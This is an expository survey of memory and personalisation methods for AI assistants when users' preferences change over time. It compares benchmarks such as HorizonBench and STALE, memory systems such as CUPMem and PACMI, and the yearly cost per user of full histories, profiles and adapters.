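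Revising the profile during a conversation moves the cost from training to use. RLPA writes a short profile before every reply, which is inexpensive with a small model. HyperTrace makes many calls to a large model and costs 2.8 cents per turn with GPT-5, or 1.3 cents for the cheaper version. At ten turns a day, the cheaper version would cost about $48 per user per year, compared with the 13 cents estimated for retraining a small private adapter every month.

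## Does giving the model the whole conversation history solve the problem?

A developer can avoid per-user training by storing each user's conversations and giving them to a general model before it replies. Unlike an adapter, the history reflects a change such as a new job as soon as the user mentions it.

The system can put the whole history in the prompt, search it for passages related to the new question, or have a model write notes after each conversation and supply the notes instead. Searching the user's history worked well on the LaMP benchmark, where the most useful past items are usually the ones most like the new request. Using the history is harder when preferences change, because it then contains evidence for both the old preference and the new one, and the model has to work out which still holds.

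### Six months with a simulated user

*HorizonBench*, the source of the 13-week survey of people's preferences, mainly tests this ability. Li and colleagues generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users, averaging about 4,300 turns or 163,000 tokens per user. They decided what each user would want at every point, then generated the conversations to match, so they know the intended answer to every question.

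Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, a rate based on the survey. When it does, two to five related preferences change together. The user mentions the event in a conversation without stating the new preferences, but later conversations sometimes reflect them.

The benchmark has 4,245 questions, 59% of them about preferences that have changed. For each question, the model reads a conversation and picks which of five possible replies best suits the user now. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually suits the old preference.

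One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a break-up, Chen asks the assistant for comfort, likes the imagery in its reply and requests "more stories like that". Over the next two months, several life events, including a fire at the restaurant and a national award, change Chen's preferences from stories to step-by-step plans. In December, the night before a radio debate about rezoning the neighbourhood, Chen asks for "a confidence jolt".

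The five replies are a story about walking to City Hall, a three-step plan for the debate, some questions to reflect on, a list of quick tips, and sympathy. The plan is the correct answer, and the story matches Chen's old preference. All five would be reasonable replies to a nervous speaker, so the model needs information about Chen's current preference to choose correctly.

### How the models did

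The best of the 25 models in the main test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below 20%, the score expected from random guessing.

Li and colleagues also tested two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences. They varied what the models could read.

| What the model read | Typical length | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
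|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 117,000 tokens | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 5,300 tokens | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 5,300 tokens | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | up to 400 words | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing everything except the relevant passages from the history didn't help either model, so finding those passages was probably not the main difficulty. Adding a sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon, so the models often had the evidence but failed to infer the change from it.

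The result is clearer for GPT-6 Astra. As a control, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox. It barely changed GPT-6 Astra's score but raised Gemini 4 Argon's by 4.6 points, close to half the gain from stating the change.

### How much of the difficulty comes from change

The 25 models averaged 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones, a gap of only 2.7 points before rounding. They did badly even when preferences had not changed, so most of their errors must have another cause.

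The scores are low partly because of how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They generated 45,006 candidates and kept a question only if five models all got it wrong without seeing the full history. This removes questions that a model could answer from the current conversation alone, but it also favours questions whose correct reply looks less natural than the others, which is how a model can score below chance. When the filter required only three of the five models to be wrong, the average score rose to 38.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%.

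The evidence that models favor old preferences is also uneven. When they answered a question about a changed preference incorrectly, they picked the reply that suited the old one 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from choosing evenly among the four wrong replies. But three different models had generated the conversations and questions, and the rate was 38.2% on questions from one of these generators and close to 25% on questions from the other two. It was much higher in some variants of the test, including 47.7% with shorter histories. The bias toward old preferences seems real, but its strength depends on how the test is built.

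Some questions may not have a clear answer, since a person who has survived a fire and won an award could still enjoy a good story. To test this, three annotators read the old preference and what the user had said about the event, then chose among five possible new preferences. A majority picked the intended one for 86.7% of 60 questions, and all three did so for 70%. The 25 models averaged only 29.9% on the questions where all three agreed, so ambiguity doesn't explain the low scores.

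However, it may explain many of Gemini 4 Argon's errors. A single annotator chose the intended preference 85% of the time, and the two newer models identified the preference expressed in a reply about 82% of the time when they read one reply at a time. If the annotators' and models' errors are independent, a system that matched one annotator at inferring changes and these models at reading replies would score roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5% with the full history. On the questions where all the annotators agreed, it scored 76.2%, compared with 33.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

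### Why search and notes lowered accuracy

Every model that Li and colleagues tested was less accurate when search results replaced the full history. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2% when it received the ten turns that shared the most distinctive words with the question. Searching by similarity of meaning gave 40% to 41%, and supplying the ten most recent turns gave 42.8%.

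The passage about the life event usually doesn't resemble the question. Chen's request for a confidence jolt is much more like the September conversation about comfort and stories than like a report of a restaurant fire. Word search found the conversation about the relevant event for only 18.5% of questions, while picking the same number of turns at random would have found it for 22.1%. A better search engine of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because it would still look for similar text, and connecting the event to the preference requires an inference about the person.

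Notes have a different weakness because the model writes them before it knows the question. If it doesn't recognise at that point that an event has changed a preference, the notes may include the request for stories but leave out the fire. Li and colleagues gave the two newer models only the relevant conversations and told them to record any preference that had changed and why, but both did worse with their notes than with the conversations themselves.

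GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with Mem0, a widely used system that extracts memories as conversations arrive, and 19.3% with the full history. Both scores are at the level of guessing, so they are weak evidence of how Mem0 would work with a stronger model.

### When the model has the new information and doesn't use it

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar problem with 400 scenarios and histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In one scenario, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. A good assistant should realise that the user has stopped cycling, even though they never say so.

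Each scenario has three tests. One is a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work. Another is a request that presupposes they do, such as one for a maintenance plan for the bike they ride every day. The last is an ordinary request, such as planning this week's commute, that mentions neither the bike nor the leg.

| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
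|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 0% | 6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 2% | 23% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 22% | 63% | 55.2% |
| LightMem, with GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 1% | 16% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem, with GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 77% | 38% | 68.0% |

When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified the old information as out of date, but it accepted that information when the user's request assumed it was still true. LightMem is an existing memory system, and CUPMem is one that Chao and colleagues developed.

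LightMem's failures show that search isn't the only obstacle. It retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the requests with a false assumption, but its answer was still wrong in 99% of those cases. When new information arrived, LightMem often found the old entry that it contradicted, but classified only 3.3% of these entries as needing an update. The rest stayed in memory alongside the new information.

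Old entries can make a model much less accurate. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models a question with four numbered statements and told them that later statements replace earlier ones. When one statement gave the current answer and the other three were unrelated, two Qwen models got all 74 questions right. Replacing one unrelated statement with an outdated version of the answer reduced accuracy to 44.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 87.8% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

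The larger model did much better. The test may also exaggerate the problem, because its "current" facts were invented, such as Thomas Kyd being the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the outdated statement therefore often matched what the models had learned in training.

*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced PersonaMem-Evo, a benchmark in which users' preferences change several times. A user might love strenuous hikes, avoid them after an injury and later take up gentle walks. The benchmark has 505 four-option questions about ten simulated users, with histories of about 175,000 tokens. A-Mem, a system that stores linked notes, averaged 47.3% across eight models.

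Xu and colleagues added a log called EvoMem, which records the old note, the new note and the reason for each revision. The average rose to 49.0%. The gain may have been so small because the model often failed to use evidence it already had. For questions about how a preference had developed, A-Mem's notes contained all the necessary evidence 92% of the time, but the model answered only 47% correctly. With the log, these figures rose to 97% and 52%. *TransMem* (2026) takes a similar approach and stores each change of preference as a separate record, so that a search can return the change itself.

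### Marking old memories as invalid

When a user states a change outright, simply replacing the old statement with the newest one works well. In a test of factual updates in *TEPA* (2026), this rule gave 89% accuracy, the same as a more elaborate method. Accuracy was 63% when the system didn't withdraw old memories.

Sorting search results by date is less reliable than replacing old entries. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used 892 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Similarity search put an outdated version first for 53% of the test questions. Re-sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time. However, one of the two models given the re-sorted results answered less accurately than before, because the outdated version was still among them.

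To replace an old statement with a new one, the system has to recognise that both are about the same thing. One common replacement method returned the current fact first for 86% of questions, but this fell to 51% when later statements used a short form of a name. Recognising that a broken leg affects a cycling habit is harder still, because the two statements don't share a subject.

CUPMem is designed to make this connection when new information arrives, before anyone asks a question. A language model checks stored entries on the same topic and on topics the new information might affect, then keeps each entry, replaces it, or marks it as outdated or uncertain. When the assistant answers, it treats only the valid entries as current. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%.

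Most of that improvement came from direct questions and questions that contained false assumptions. On ordinary requests, which are probably the most common in real use, CUPMem reached 38%, well below the 63% that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached when given the plain history. Some of STALE's scenarios are also debatable. In one, finding a scorpion in a boot is supposed to show that the user no longer lives in Portland, though they could be on holiday.

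CUPMem also requires a lot of computation. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts 60 of the harder STALE scenarios to a setting where an AI agent rejoins a team after an absence. Its own method checks old memories when the agent returns instead of when new information arrives.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Three cheaper methods | 30–33% | about 217,000 |
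| TRACE | 58.9% | 500,000 |
| CUPMem | 80.6% | 1,995,000 |

On a separate benchmark where the updates were explicit, TRACE did not consistently outperform the methods that use less computation. The extra computation seems worthwhile mainly when the system has to infer the change.

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores links between memories. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the system marks the old address as superseded and follows the links to restaurant suggestions and commuting plans that depended on it. Before answering, it also checks whether the question assumes something outdated. PACMI got 99% of 300 test questions right, compared with 90% for the best alternative.

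The test used only six memories per case, and annotators supplied the links, which a real system would have to find. The links also helped less than the check on the question. When PACMI didn't follow links, it made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the check, it made 50 errors instead of 3 on the 100 questions with an outdated assumption.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, a method that overwrote old memories answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI, which marks old memories instead, answered all of them correctly. Keeping old preferences is also useful because they can become current again, as when a broken leg heals. *HabitusMem* (2026) adds a separate label for information that is still true but that the user has asked the assistant to stop using.

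### What a long history costs to run

Keeping the history avoids training but makes every message require more computation or memory, because the model has to either reprocess the history or store the results of processing it. Those stored results, called the cache, are far larger than the text. According to *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (2026), the cache for Qwen2.5-7B takes 56 KB per token and outgrows a 3.8 GB compressed copy of the model within a month of use. An average *HorizonBench* history would need about 9 GB, more than 1,000 times the size of an OPPU adapter. The text alone would take less than 1 MB, so a provider can save space by deleting the cache between sessions and reprocessing the history when the user returns.

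*Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic charge 10% of the normal price for cached tokens. The discount applies only if the provider has processed the same text recently, and the cost of each message still grows with the history.

The table gives a rough yearly cost for a user who sends ten messages a day in one sitting. It assumes a price of $1 per million input tokens and a history that stays at 163,000 tokens, although a real history would keep growing. The adapter figure is the earlier estimate for monthly retraining. All the figures leave out the cost of generating the replies.

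| What the system uses | Yearly cost per user |
|---|---|
| Full history, processed again for every message | $595 |
| Full history, cached after the first message each day | $113 |
| A written profile of 500 tokens | $1.80 |
| A private adapter, retrained monthly | $0.13 |

Memory systems fall in between. In *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026), three of them (Mem0, Zep and MemOS) used 21% to 27% of the tokens that the full history required. This saves a lot on the first message of the day, but later in the same sitting, a cached history at 10% of the normal price can be cheaper than notes at full price. Maintaining the notes carefully can also cancel out the saving. At the same assumed price, CUPMem's two million tokens per scenario would cost about $2.

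A small trained profile therefore takes far less compute to run, but these experiments don't show whether it would be more accurate when preferences change. Li and colleagues didn't test private adapters, or models such as RLPA that learn to revise a profile, on *HorizonBench*. Their generator records the user's true preferences throughout, so developers could use it to train such models to infer new preferences from life events.
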